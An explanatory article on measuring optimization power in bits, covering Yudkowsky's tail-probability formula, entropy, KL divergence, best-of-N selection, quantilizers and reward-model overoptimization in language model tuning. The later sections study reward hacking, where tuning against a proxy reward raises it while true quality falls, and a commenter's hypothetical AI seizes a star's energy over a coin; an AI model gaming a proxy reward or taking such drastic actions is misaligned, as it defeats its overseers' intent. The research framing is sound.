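# Measuring optimization power as entropy reduction relative to a preference ordering

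## What a measure of optimization takes in and gives out

Optimization power measures, in bits, how strongly a process steers events toward results that rank high by some standard. The process may be a person, a chess program or natural selection. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence, proposed the measure in blog essays of September and October 2008. Other researchers have since corrected the measure or proposed alternatives, and much of their disagreement is about what one must know about a system to score it.

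*Belief in Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2008) illustrates steering with a drive to the airport. A friend drives you through a city you don't know, and at each intersection you can't guess whether the car will turn left, turn right or go straight. Yet before you get in, you can predict that the drive will end at the airport, and you would be just as confident if your friend lived on the other side of town. You can predict this because you know that your friend wants you to catch your flight, plans well enough and knows the streets. The usual method of working forward from the present, as an astronomer does with the planets, doesn't work here.

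Someone too weak at chess to guess Garry Kasparov's next move can still expect the game to end in one of the many positions that count as wins for Kasparov. The stronger they think Kasparov is, the more probability they put on those positions. So a belief about a player's strength already contains a quantity. The open questions are how to extract it and whether the same can be done for a driver, a species or a machine.

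### Four inputs

Measuring optimization first requires an *outcome space*, the set of possible results that includes the actual one. For the drive, it might be every place the car could be an hour later. In *Optimization* (2008), Yudkowsky considers all the ways to arrange the roughly 10<sup>29</sup> atoms in a Toyota Corolla. Almost none of these arrangements is a vehicle, and most small changes to the car's air conditioner would stop it from working.

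A *preference ordering* ranks these outcomes from worse to better without specifying how much better. It need not belong to a mind, since Yudkowsky allows the ordering to be implicit in what a process does. But it must be an ordering, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the two usual conditions for one. Completeness means that for any two options, one is at least as good as the other. Transitivity means that if B is at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A. Natural selection can violate transitivity when one gene variant displaces a second, the second displaces a third, and the third displaces the first. Yudkowsky concludes that a population going through such a cycle is not optimizing anything as it does so.

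The *baseline distribution* gives the probabilities of outcomes when the optimizer is absent or inactive. In the simplest case, all outcomes are equally likely and can simply be counted. For the drive, the baseline might be a car that turns at random at every corner or one that stays parked, and the two choices need not give the same score. A baseline is necessary because a confident prediction alone proves very little. A commenter on *Belief in Intelligence* pointed out that if a physical system drifts toward disorder, someone who is 99.9999% sure it will land in a class containing 99.9999% of all its states knows nothing.

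The last input is the achieved result, which may be a single outcome (the car is at the airport) or an *achieved distribution*, meaning the probabilities of outcomes when the system acts. Yudkowsky's measure combines the four inputs by taking the baseline probability of an outcome at least as good as the achieved one and converting it into bits.

### Rankings and utilities

An ordering is enough for that measure, but it leaves out how much better one outcome is than another, which many people want to count. If someone ranks Amsterdam, Bangkok and Cardiff from worst to best as holidays, Bangkok may be almost as good as Cardiff or barely better than Amsterdam, and the ranking is the same in both cases.

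We can't compare gambles by assigning numbers to ranked outcomes and averaging them, because the averages depend on which numbers we choose. Suppose one coin toss leads to outcomes numbered 2 and 4, and another to outcomes numbered 0 and 5. The averages are 3 and 2.5, so the first toss looks better. If we change the top outcome's number from 5 to 10, the ranking stays the same, but the second toss now averages 5 and looks better. Choosing between these gambles therefore requires more than a ranking of their outcomes.

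A *utility function* supplies it. The method, which goes back to Frank Ramsey in 1926 and to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944, is to ask about lotteries. Offer someone either Bangkok for certain or a lottery that yields Cardiff with some probability and Amsterdam otherwise, and adjust the probability until she does not care which she gets. If that happens at 3/4, then Bangkok lies three quarters of the way up from Amsterdam to Cardiff. One may write the utilities as 0, 3/4 and 1. One may equally write them as 1, 4 and 5, which multiplies each by four and adds one. The choice is like that between Celsius and Fahrenheit. Both sets of numbers agree on the ratio of differences:

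$$\frac{3/4-0}{1-0}=\frac{4-1}{5-1}=\frac{3}{4}.$$

Only such ratios are meaningful in a utility function. Any measure of optimization that uses one must respect this, because a score that doubles when all the utilities are doubled partly reflects how someone chose to write them down. In *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel (2023) call any definition with this defect "very questionable", and in their sequel, *Optimisation Measures* (2023), they formally require the score to stay the same when the utilities are shifted by a constant or multiplied by a positive number.

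### Bits, surprise and entropy

Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, took the word "bit" from J. W. Tukey and used it for the amount of information that a device with two stable positions, such as a relay, can store. Each added relay doubles the number of states, so *N* relays have 2<sup>*N*</sup> states and store *N* bits. A teletype that can send any of 32 symbols conveys up to five bits per symbol.

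The same logarithm measures surprise. An outcome with probability *p* carries log<sub>2</sub>(1/*p*) bits, so heads on a fair coin carries one bit and any particular one of eight equally likely outcomes carries three. *Three tutorial lectures on entropy and counting* (2014) motivates this choice with three conditions: surprise should depend only on probability, be zero for a certain event, and add across independent events. The logarithm meets the last condition because the probabilities of independent events multiply, and logarithms turn products into sums. Logarithms also keep the numbers small. Twenty bits corresponds to about one chance in a million, and some outcomes are far less likely than that. Yudkowsky remarks that one would need far more than a trillion random shufflings of a book's letters to get a play as good as Shakespeare's.

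*Entropy* is the average surprise of a whole distribution:

$$H(P)=\sum_x P(x)\log_2\frac{1}{P(x)}.$$

In *What Is Entropy?*, John Baez (2024) describes entropy as the amount of information we do not know about a situation but could in principle learn. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands on one side two thirds of the time has about 0.92 bits, since the result is a little easier to guess. Eight equally likely outcomes have 3 bits.

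Steering means reducing this kind of uncertainty, but only about things that matter to the ranking. Yudkowsky explains the restriction in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) with a switch whose unknown position decides whether the world survives. Forcing the switch into the good position removes one bit of entropy from it, and by the second law of thermodynamics that bit has to go somewhere, perhaps into a photon of waste heat. Total physical entropy does not fall, but disorder relative to the preference ordering does, because nobody cares about the photon. The example also shows that the number of bits does not measure how important an outcome is, since saving the world here takes exactly one.

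*KL divergence* (short for Kullback–Leibler) measures how far one distribution *P* is from another, *Q*:

$$D(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_x P(x)\log_2\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}.$$

The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. It also depends on their order. A coin that lands heads three times in four diverges from a fair coin by about 0.19 bits, while a fair coin diverges from the biased one by about 0.21. Suppose the baseline is the eight equally likely outcomes, ranked from worst to best, and a system acts so that only the two best remain possible, each with probability one half. The achieved distribution then diverges from the baseline by 2 bits, and the entropy falls from 3 bits to 1. Both results would be the same if the system had left only the two worst outcomes, because neither quantity depends on the ranking. The preference ordering therefore has to enter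 a measure of optimization separately.

*Mutual information* is the average number of bits by which learning one variable reduces the entropy of another. If a witness truthfully reports only whether the result was among the upper four of the eight outcomes, four possibilities remain, so entropy falls from 3 bits to 2 and the mutual information between report and result is 1 bit. If she instead answers by tossing her own coin, the mutual information is zero. Mutual information matters for steering because a driver who learns nothing about closed roads cannot adapt her turns to them.

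### What people want the number for

One use of a measure is to compare processes. Given the same outcomes, ranking and baseline, a process that scores 20 bits has hit a target about a thousand times narrower than one that scores 10. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel hoped for more. "Information" was a vague word until Shannon gave it a unit that applies to both telegraphs and television, and they asked whether optimization might be universal in the same way. Their sequel reports mostly discouraging results. Theoretical work often assumes that such a quantity exists. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) represents the "optimizing power" of an AI system as a parameter *k*. When *k* is zero, the initial distribution over states of the world is unchanged, and as *k* grows, probability concentrates on the states the system values most. A measure would have to recover something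 like *k* from an actual system.

People also want to recognize an optimizer by its results. Yudkowsky imagines finding alien machinery whose cables are flexible superconductors that work at high temperatures. An engineer could tell that something had optimized them for carrying current without knowing what the current was for. A result that is very improbable under the baseline is evidence that something else helped produce it. But Yudkowsky points out that any particular string of thirty coin tosses has a probability of about one in a billion, so if we may decide afterwards that some mind wanted exactly the string that appeared, every string scores thirty bits. Recognizing an optimizer therefore requires some limits on which preferences we may ascribe. This problem is close to what the philosopher Daniel Dennett calls the intentional stance, which means predicting a system by treating it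 as a rational agent.

*Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026), which invites mathematicians to work on the subject, treats agency as a matter of degree, with a thermostat low on the scale and a chess engine higher up. It calls for definitions of "goal" and "belief" that are precise enough to measure. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) gives a philosophical reason for measuring goal-directedness and also a practical one, that many worries about harm from AI depend on whether a system pursues goals.

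### Optimization power and intelligence

Yudkowsky distinguishes optimization power from intelligence, which he measures by dividing optimization power by the resources used. Without that division, a program that tries every possibility and keeps the best gets the highest possible score. A commenter on *Optimization* objected that a measure which ignores time and effort usually favors this kind of exhaustive search. Yudkowsky calls evolution stupid by the divided measure because it needed vastly more time and material than human engineers use, even though it built the butterfly and they could not. The division is hard to carry out because hours, energy and computer memory have no common unit.

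*Measuring Optimization Power* ends with a separate claim, that intelligence is "efficient cross-domain optimization". Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Kasparov in 1997, lacked the breadth this requires because it could steer only chess games. In *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* (2008), Yudkowsky compares his view with earlier ones from AI researchers that share parts of it: Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter stress a wide range of environments, Ray Kurzweil stresses limited resources, and Douglas Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum stress the speed of finding a solution in an immense search space. When a reader asked what distinguished optimization power from wealth, which also lets people reach unlikely goals, Yudkowsky replied that he did not equate intelligence with raw bits in an arbitrary domain. A rich but foolish person can score well on optimization power, but this is not a flaw in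 it as a measure of steering.

### Two tests

If the number is to give "agent" a precise sense, agents should score high and everything else should score low. One reader of *Belief in Intelligence* objected that a pinball's path is nearly impossible to calculate, yet everyone knows the ball will end in the hole at the bottom, and nobody thinks gravity is intelligent. Another replied that the odds of each bounce are enough to predict where the ball ends up, but the odds of each of Kasparov's moves are not enough to predict that he will win. That is true of the odds a weak player could state, but someone with a full table of Kasparov's move probabilities in every position could predict his victories, so the difference seems to depend at least partly on what the observer knows. A third reader noted that a thermostat switches the heating on and off at unpredictable times but holds a predictable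 temperature, and argued that all control systems behave this way. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) takes the most sceptical position, that no objective measure of goal-directedness is possible and that a score indicates only how well a formal model fits the system.

The other test is whether the score stays the same when the outcomes are described differently. If we divide the city into 1,024 blocks of equal weight and rank the block containing the airport above all the others, arriving there is a one-in-1,024 result, worth 10 bits. If we instead record only whether the drive reached the airport, and give those two outcomes equal weight, the same drive is worth 1 bit. The two scores agree if the probability of "not at the airport" is the sum of the probabilities of the 1,023 blocks it replaces, but the 10 bits then depend on someone's decision to give the blocks equal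 weight.

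## How improbable is an outcome at least this good

To score an outcome by Yudkowsky's method, rank all the possible outcomes, then pick out the achieved one together with every outcome that ranks equal to it or higher. Add up their baseline probabilities. The sum is the *tail probability*, the chance of doing at least this well with no optimizer at work. Optimization power is minus its base-2 logarithm:

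$$\mathrm{OP}(x)=-\log_2\sum_{y\succeq x}P(y).$$

Here *x* is the achieved outcome, *P* is the baseline distribution, and *y* ⪰ *x* means *y* is at least as good as *x*. Each halving of the tail probability adds one bit.

The sum has to include the better outcomes as well as the achieved one, because in a large outcome space every exact result is improbable. Any particular order of a shuffled deck of cards carries about 226 bits of surprise. But if you don't care what order the cards are in, all the orders are tied, so the tail probability is 1 and the score is zero.

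### Eight equally likely states

Stuart Armstrong, who writes on the risks of AI, illustrated the formula in 2012 with eight equally likely states, X0 to X7, ranked from worst to best. If a system brings about X6, two of the eight states (X6 and X7) are at least as good, so the tail probability is 1/4 and the score is 2 bits.

| Achieved state | States at least as good | Tail probability | Score in bits |
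|---|---|---|---|
| X0 | 8 | 1 | 0 |
| X1 | 7 | 7/8 | 0.19 |
| X2 | 6 | 3/4 | 0.42 |
| X3 | 5 | 5/8 | 0.68 |
| X4 | 4 | 1/2 | 1 |
| X5 | 3 | 3/8 | 1.42 |
| X6 | 2 | 1/4 | 2 |
| X7 | 1 | 1/8 | 3 |

Each of the eight states carries 3 bits of surprise, but only the best one scores 3 bits. No system can score higher, however capable it is, because no outcome is better than that one. A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* imagined an AI whose only goal is to keep a certain coin from landing heads. It vaporizes the coin, then encloses a star in machinery to power a search of the universe in case someone tricked it and the coin survives. It still scores at most one bit, because an ordinary toss would have avoided heads half the time.

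In *How to measure optimisation power* (2012), Armstrong raised the related worry that the score reflects how hard a solution is to find but not how good it is, so an AI could beat the human solution by ten thousand bits and be only slightly better off. A commenter replied that such cases result from the problem itself. If half of all solutions achieve at least 99% of the possible value, one bit is enough to get one of them, and another hundred bits can't add much. I think the commenter is right about what the number means, but concedes Armstrong's point that bits alone don't measure how much a system has changed anything we care about.

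### Lucky scores and added scores

Suppose the baseline alone picks the outcome. The outcomes that score at least *b* bits all sit at the top of the ranking. Take the lowest of them: its tail includes all the others, and since it scores at least *b* bits, that tail has a probability of at most 2<sup>−*b*</sup>. Hence

$$\Pr{}_{P}(\mathrm{OP}\ge b)\le 2^{-b}.$$

An outcome therefore reaches 20 bits or more by luck at most about once in a million tries. With the eight states, the bound is exact at 2 bits, because X6 and X7 are the states that reach at least 2 bits and their combined probability is 1/4.

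Luck does not average zero, however. The mean of the eight scores in the table is about 1.09 bits. As the number of equally likely, untied outcomes grows, the mean rises toward 1.44. A continuous baseline gives exactly this limit, because the tail probability of a random draw is then equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1:

$$-\int_0^1\log_2 u\,du=\frac{1}{\ln 2}\approx 1.44.$$

The bound and these averages follow from Yudkowsky's formula, though his essays don't include them. A system that achieves X4 and scores 1 bit has done slightly worse than luck on average. In *Technical Issues in the Interpretation of S-values*, Greenland and Rafi (2020) give the same average of 1.44 bits for a statistic with the same formula. They mention that the statistician I. J. Good in effect subtracted this average from each score, but they choose not to because it makes small scores negative.

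Scores from independent tasks seem to add. In Armstrong's example, a system hits a target of probability 1/4 in one task (2 bits) and a target of probability 1/8 in another (3 bits). The chance of hitting both by luck is 1/32, or 5 bits.

This works only if "at least as good" means at least as good on each task separately. That comparison is not a complete ordering, because it can't rank one pair of results against another that is better on one task and worse on the other. Suppose that both tasks have Armstrong's eight states, that the system values them at 0 to 7, and that it ranks pairs by their total value. Reaching X6 in one task and X7 in the other gives a total of 13. Three of the 64 possible pairs total at least 13, because the reverse pair now counts too, so the joint score is about 4.4 bits instead of 5. The gap is larger for two results of X4, which score 1 bit each but only about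 1.2 bits together.

A sum of scores also doesn't measure surprise the way a single score does. Greenland and Rafi called their statistic additive in preprints, then corrected themselves because the sum overstates the combined evidence from independent tests. By their method, chance alone produces a total of at least 5 bits over two tasks with continuous baselines about one time in seven, which is as often as it produces a single score of at least 2.8 bits.

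### Whether the number is an entropy

Yudkowsky writes that the procedure amounts to "calculating the entropy of something" and calls the result negentropy, a shortfall of entropy, relative to a preference ordering. A commenter asked for the formula behind this description. One can supply it with the KL divergence. Let *A* be the set of outcomes at least as good as the achieved one, and confine the baseline to *A* without changing the relative probabilities inside it. The confined distribution diverges from the original by

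$$D\big(P(\cdot\mid A)\,\|\,P\big)=\sum_{y\in A}\frac{P(y)}{P(A)}\log_2\frac{1}{P(A)}=-\log_2P(A),$$

which is exactly the optimization power. If all outcomes are equally likely, it is also the fall in entropy.

With an uneven baseline, optimization power can differ from the reduction in entropy. Suppose a bad outcome has a probability of 98% and two good ones have 1% each. The baseline entropy is only about 0.16 bits, because the bad outcome is nearly certain. Confining the distribution to the two good outcomes raises the entropy to 1 bit, yet the worse of them represents 5.6 bits of optimization power.

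The entropy of a system's outcomes is an even poorer guide to its optimization power. A system that makes X0 certain and one that makes X7 certain both leave zero entropy, but the first has an optimization power of 0 and the second has 3. "Entropy reduction" describes the measure correctly only when the baseline is uniform and the ranking determines which outcomes are kept.

### Gambles between outcomes

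Armstrong tested the comparison with entropy on a system that brings about X4 or X7 with equal probability. The entropy of such a mixture is the average of the two states' entropies, plus one bit for not knowing which state is actual.

If optimization power followed this rule, the mixture would score 3 bits (the average of 1 and 3, plus 1). That is the same score as getting X7 for certain, but an even chance of X7 or something worse can't be as good as X7. Armstrong concluded that uncertainty alone cannot increase optimization power.

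Dropping the extra bit gives the mixture 2 bits, the same as X6. Armstrong rejected this too. If the utility of X7 rises from 7 to ten trillion, the ranking and all the scores stay the same, but the mixture is now far better than X6. If the utility of X6 then rises to ten trillion minus one, X6 becomes far better than the mixture, but both still score 2 bits.

He then tried treating every mixture of the eight states as an outcome, with a uniform baseline over all of them. X7 for certain is then a single point among infinitely many, so its tail probability is zero and its score is infinite. Averaging would give an enormous score even to a gamble that yields X0 almost always and X7 with a probability of 10<sup>−1000</sup>, although nearly every other mixture is better. Armstrong decided that no averaging rule could work and that the outcome space must include any mixed outcomes a system might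 cause from the start. He found this uncomfortable because a Bayesian treats a mixture as uncertainty about which outcome will occur, not as another outcome.

Several commenters thought he had asked too much of the measure. One said he was mixing up preferences and utilities, and that each could have its own kind of optimization power. Another didn't object to the infinite score, since nobody achieves absolute certainty. This commenter proposed scoring a mixture by the share of all mixtures whose expected utility is at least as high, and saw no reason to expect the results to average. A third wanted to count the system's possible outputs, because a machine can't half-produce one output and half-produce another.

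The strongest objection is that the measure confuses preferences with utilities. A score based only on a ranking can't show which gamble is better. Yudkowsky had already made this point in *Optimization*, where he asks for a utility function when outcomes are uncertain and counts the plans with equal or greater expected utility. An average score is still a reasonable description of how far up the ranking a system usually gets, and *Towards Measures of Optimisation* uses it to score actions. But a high average doesn't necessarily indicate good choices. If X7 has a utility of ten trillion and X6 has a utility of 6, a sensible system would give up a certain X6 for a 40% chance of X7 and a 60% chance of X0, even though its average score would fall from 2 bits to 1.2.

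### A high score as evidence

Yudkowsky takes a high score as strong evidence of an optimizer, because a result this good would be surprising if none were around.

Statisticians make the same calculation when they test a hypothesis. The *p-value* is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the hypothesis were true. In *Semantic and Cognitive Tools to Aid Statistical Science*, Rafi and Greenland (2019) recommend converting it into bits by taking minus its base-2 logarithm, which they call the S-value. A result of *s* bits is as surprising as *s* heads in a row from a fair coin. The conventional threshold of 0.05 is about 4.3 bits. Optimization power is the S-value for the hypothesis that the baseline produced the outcome, where the outcome's rank in the preference ordering determines how extreme it is.

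Rafi and Greenland's warnings therefore apply here too. An S-value measures evidence only against the tested hypothesis, and it tests that hypothesis jointly with every background assumption. So a score of 20 bits is evidence that something is wrong with the baseline account. There may be an optimizer, or the baseline probabilities may be wrong.

A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* made a stronger objection, that Yudkowsky's reading repeats a familiar fallacy about p-values. To decide between two hypotheses, we should compare how probable each makes the event that happened. The ratio of these probabilities, the *likelihood ratio*, doesn't depend on better outcomes that did not happen. Suppose we know that any optimizer in the area would deliver at least 100 bits, and we observe a 10-bit outcome. An outcome at least this good would happen by chance only once in 1,024 times, yet it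 is evidence against an optimizer, because an optimizer would have done far better.

The commenter allowed that the inference might work if an optimizer were equally likely to deliver any number of bits. A short calculation bears this out, with a discount. Let the baseline be continuous, and let an optimizer be equally likely to score anything from 0 to 100 bits. The likelihood ratio in favor of the optimizer at a score of *b* bits is then

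$$\frac{1/100}{2^{-b}\ln 2}=\frac{2^{b}}{100\ln 2}.$$

At 20 bits the ratio is about 15,000 to 1, and at 10 bits it is about 15 to 1, well below 2^10, or 1,024. At 5 bits it is below one half, so the outcome is evidence for luck. Greenland and Rafi cite a similar but more general result that, under fairly strong restrictions on the rival hypotheses, a p-value of 0.05 can raise the odds against the tested hypothesis by a factor of at most 2.46, well below 1/0.05, or 20.

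The objection shows that a high score alone does not establish the presence of an optimizer, but the score still describes how far up the ranking an outcome lies. Commenters on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* disagreed about whether using the score to infer an optimizer can be separated from using it to describe an outcome's rank. One argued that if optimization is surprise, a programmer who knows where their search algorithm will end up cannot regard it as optimizing. Another replied that the surprise is relative to the assumption that no optimizer exists, which the programmer can consider without believing it. This reply works, provided that the programmer can say what would have happened without the algorithm.

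### Time, trials and effort

The formula doesn't include the time or computation a system uses. Tim Tyler, commenting on *Optimization*, said the number mostly reflects the size of the problem space and leaves out how many trials there are and how many must happen one after another. He suggested calling it a "factor" instead of a power.

Shane Legg objected that the measure does not account for the structure of the search space. A tiny target in a gigantic space is trivial to find if the space slopes smoothly toward it, while a larger target in a smaller space may be practically impossible to find if nothing guides the search. A very simple program on modest hardware can therefore get a massive score. Yudkowsky had introduced the measure to quantify the power of a mind, but Legg did not think anyone would call such a program a powerful mind.

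Another reader gave the example of printing ten million binary digits in which no two neighbors differ. Only two strings qualify, all zeros and all ones, so printing either scores 9,999,999 bits. Writing a pleasant song as an MP3 file of the same length is much harder but scores lower, because many more strings qualify. Under *How to measure optimisation power*, a commenter compared subtraction with finding values that make a logical formula true. If the two tasks are set up so that a random guess is equally likely to succeed at each, they score the same number of bits, even though subtraction is easy and no known method solves the logical problem quickly in every case.

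Yudkowsky replied that these examples confuse how hard a problem feels with how much optimization goes into solving it. The string of identical digits looks easy because we see the short program that prints it. Someone who could only submit random strings to a checker would find it harder to produce than the song. He also described our sense that a solution is obvious as a kind of baseline that gives most of its weight to the places a clever searcher looks first. Scores measured from that baseline would be closer to what impresses people, but the measure would then depend partly on the searcher's own intelligence.

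Legg was not persuaded, and he was right that the raw score can't rank minds. But the reply supports the narrower claim that the score measures what a process accomplishes relative to a stated baseline, whether or not it was difficult to accomplish.

The discussion of Armstrong's 2012 question gave a more direct answer to the complaint about time. The formula scores the outcome a system achieves, and a real system has limited time to achieve it. If an AI faces destruction in a year and spends that year on an exhaustive search without finishing, it accomplishes nothing, and the solution it would eventually have found doesn't count toward its score. The critic conceded most of the point but insisted that someone must state the limits, since an exhaustive search will score differently if it runs for ten minutes than if it runs for ten years. The defender agreed that the score applies to a whole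 system, including its hardware and power supply, rather than to an abstract algorithm.

A contributor to *Seq Rerun Measuring Optimization Power*, a later discussion of the essay, suggested counting bits per second instead. Someone objected that this measure would be proportional to clock speed, and that running a desk calculator a billion times faster does not make it intelligent.

### Deep Blue's growing score

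If scores add over independent tasks, Deep Blue's total increases with every game it wins, even though the machine stays the same. Yudkowsky accepts this. Kasparov and Deep Blue both had to do new work in every game, while the programmers worked once and could then win any number of games by pressing a button. He thinks we should compare Kasparov with Deep Blue, and the programmers with something like natural selection.

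A commenter found it odd that running a machine more times should make it more powerful, and reduced the problem to a puzzle with eight equally likely states. Six are tied for worst, a seventh is better and the eighth is best. A machine that always reaches the best state scores 3 bits on one run and a total of 6 bits over two. The commenter proposed calling this total the optimization *pressure* exerted and using *power* only for the expected score per run.

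The expected score has to be estimated. If another machine reaches the second-best state twice and the best state once, it scores 7 bits over three runs, or about 2.3 per run. But it may have been unlucky in those runs. If it reaches the best state 9,999 times in 10,000 over the long run, its power is almost 3 bits.

Expected score per run is a better basis for comparing machines than total score, because even random runs add up to a large total. Someone who scrambles this puzzle at random averages 0.625 bits per run, or about 625 bits over a thousand runs, which is more than the 600 bits a perfect solver scores in two hundred.

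## Picking the best of many random candidates

Scrambling a puzzle many times and keeping the best result works better than scrambling it once. Each doubling of the number of random candidates adds about one bit of optimization power, which gives the bit a practical meaning.

Suppose a procedure draws *N* candidates independently from the baseline and keeps the one that ranks highest. With a continuous baseline and no ties, the chance that a candidate scores at least *s* is exactly *e*<sup>−*s*</sup>, with *s* in nats (the unit that goes with natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits). Light bulbs that fail at random without aging follow the same law. If each of *N* bulbs lasts an hour on average, the first failure comes after 1/*N* of an hour on average, the second after a further 1/(*N* − 1), and the last bulb burns alone for one more hour. The kept candidate has the highest score, so it corresponds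 to the last bulb to fail. Adding the waiting times and converting to bits gives

$$E[\mathrm{OP}]=\frac{1}{\ln 2}\left(1+\frac12+\dots+\frac1N\right)=\frac{H_N}{\ln 2},$$

where *H<sub>N</sub>* is called the *N*-th harmonic number. A single draw scores 1.44 bits, the chance average. For *N* = 1,024 the harmonic number is about 7.51 and the expected score is 10.83 bits. For large *N* the formula is close to log<sub>2</sub>*N* + 0.83, so 2,048 candidates give 11.83 bits.

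A system that scores 20 bits has therefore done about as well as a random search that keeps the best of nearly 600,000 candidates. The system may have used a different method, though. For example, an engineer who understands the problem may produce an equally good design on the first attempt.

### Estimating the number of candidates

One reply to Armstrong's 2012 question proposed running this comparison backwards. Given an outcome, ask how probable it would be as the best of *N* random options, for every possible *N*, and report that whole function in place of a single score. If a fraction *u* of the baseline ranks below the outcome, the likelihood of *N* is

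$$L(N)=N\,u^{N-1}.$$

An outcome with a tail probability of 1/1,024 scores 10 bits, and the likelihood of *N* given that outcome peaks at about 1,023. An *N* ten times smaller has about a quarter of the peak likelihood, while an *N* ten times larger has only about one 800th. Using this likelihood function therefore resolves the objection that a 10-bit outcome is evidence against an optimizer that always delivers at least 100 bits, because an *N* of 2<sup>100</sup> has practically no likelihood.

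With discrete states, the likelihood is the chance that the best of *N* draws is exactly the observed state. In Armstrong's example of eight equally likely states, if the observed state is X6, the likelihood is highest when *N* is about 5. If it is X7, the best state, the likelihood is 1 − (7/8)<sup>*N*</sup>, which keeps rising with *N*. Reaching the best state can therefore show that a system is at least fairly strong, but it can't set an upper limit on the system's strength.

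The commenter conceded that such functions are hard to compute and communicate, and suggested reporting a best estimate of *N* along with its precision. Another difficulty is that real optimizers often work on one another's output. If one system picks the best of *N* options and a second picks the best of *M* options that the first produced, the two together don't necessarily resemble a single system picking the best of *N* × *M*.

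### Divergence and score

KL divergence gives a smaller number for the same procedure. Keeping the best of *N* makes an outcome with tail probability *t* more probable than the baseline does by a factor of *N*(1 − *t*)<sup>*N*−1</sup>. Averaging the logarithm of this factor over the kept candidates gives

$$D=\ln N-\frac{N-1}{N}\ \text{nats}.$$

For *N* = 1,024 that is 5.93 nats, or 8.56 bits, which is 2.27 bits less than the expected score.

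The score and the divergence differ because the score includes luck. If the best of 1,024 candidates happens to fall in the top millionth of the ranking, it scores about 20 bits. But the procedure made that outcome at most 1,024 times as probable as before, so it contributes no more than 10 bits to the divergence. With *N* = 1, the procedure changes nothing, so the divergence is zero, but the average score is still 1.44 bits.

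Divergence ignores the ranking, so a procedure that keeps the *worst* of 1,024 candidates has the same divergence as one that keeps the best, 8.56 bits, although its average score is about a thousandth of a bit.

### Drawing from the top fraction

A system can also optimize to a limited degree by drawing at random from the best fraction *q* of the baseline. Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), called such a system a *quantilizer*. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced her work, explains the motive with the example of a machine told to make money on the stock market. If the machine's utility function omits market crashes, maximizing that function may cause one.

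A quantilizer samples from the top fraction *q* of the baseline distribution. This multiplies the probabilities there by 1/*q*, so its KL divergence from the baseline is exactly log<sub>2</sub>(1/*q*) bits. If the baseline is continuous, the quantilizer's average score is 1.44 bits higher than this divergence, because a random member of the top fraction usually scores noticeably above the cutoff.

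| *N* | Best of *N*: average score | Best of *N*: divergence | Top 1/*N*: average score | Top 1/*N*: divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.44 | 0 | 1.44 | 0 |
| 2 | 2.16 | 0.28 | 2.44 | 1 |
| 16 | 4.88 | 2.65 | 5.44 | 4 |
| 1,024 | 10.83 | 8.56 | 11.44 | 10 |
| 2,048 | 11.83 | 9.56 | 12.44 | 11 |

Which rule looks better depends on what we hold fixed. A quantilizer limited to 8.56 bits of divergence has to draw from the top 1/377, and it averages 10.00 bits, less than the best of 1,024 candidates. If we instead require that no outcome become more than 1,024 times as probable as before, drawing from the top 1/1,024 gives the highest average score.

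The second limit is the one that matters for safety. If one random trading plan in a million would crash the market, a quantilizer with *q* = 1/1,000 causes a crash at most one time in a thousand, even if its utility function ranks those plans highest. But the guarantee depends on the baseline. If one random plan in a thousand would cause a crash, the same quantilizer could cause one every time.

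### A budget for tuning language models

Developers of language models use KL divergence as a working measure of optimization. They have people compare pairs of a model's answers, and they train a second model, the *reward model*, to predict which answer people will prefer. They then tune the language model to produce answers with high predicted rewards. Because the reward model is an approximation, they often limit how far the tuned model may diverge from the baseline, which is its behavior before tuning.

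In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens as the divergence grows. Human labels were too expensive for so many measurements, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and treated its "gold" scores as the truth. They trained smaller proxy models on most of the 100,000 pairs of answers it labeled, then optimized against a proxy either by keeping the best of *N* answers or by reinforcement learning, which adjusts the language model step by step toward rewarded answers.

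The gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy score went on rising. Writing *d* for the square root of the KL divergence, they fitted the gold score with

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}=d(\alpha-\beta\ln d).$$

The constants α and β differ between the two methods and vary with the proxy's size and training data. The best-of-*N* curve peaks at *d* = α/(2β), after which more optimization makes the result worse. The researchers chose this formula using data up to *N* = 1,000, then confirmed that it held up to 60,000.

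Within a single method, KL divergence worked well as a scale. Language models of two different sizes reached their peak gold scores at almost the same divergence. But reinforcement learning used far more divergence than best-of-*N* for the same improvement, so Gao and colleagues concluded that KL divergence should not be used to compare amounts of optimization between methods. A change unrelated to reward adds divergence without improving either score, while a small, well-targeted change can alter behavior a great deal with little divergence. When they plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead of against divergence, the two methods looked much more alike.

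*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits methods that tune a model directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. It used the share of answers that GPT-4 preferred in place of the gold score, and the curve's typical error was half that of a quadratic fit.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (2024) that the formula ln *N* − (*N* − 1)/*N*, which researchers had treated as the exact divergence of best-of-*N*, is only an upper bound. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely answers, one better than the other. However large *N* is, best-of-*N* can at most make the better answer certain, which is a divergence of 1 bit, while the formula gives 8.5 bits at *N* = 1,000.

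The formula's error comes from drawing the same answer more than once. If no single answer has a probability above δ, the formula is too high by at most 2*N*(*N* − 1)δ nats. The formula is therefore nearly exact for long texts, because each one is extremely improbable, provided *N* is not too large. But if the best answer has a probability of 1%, as it might on a short factual question, the divergence can't exceed about 6.6 bits. Beirami and colleagues also offer an estimator that uses the probability of the selected answer and is closer to the true divergence.

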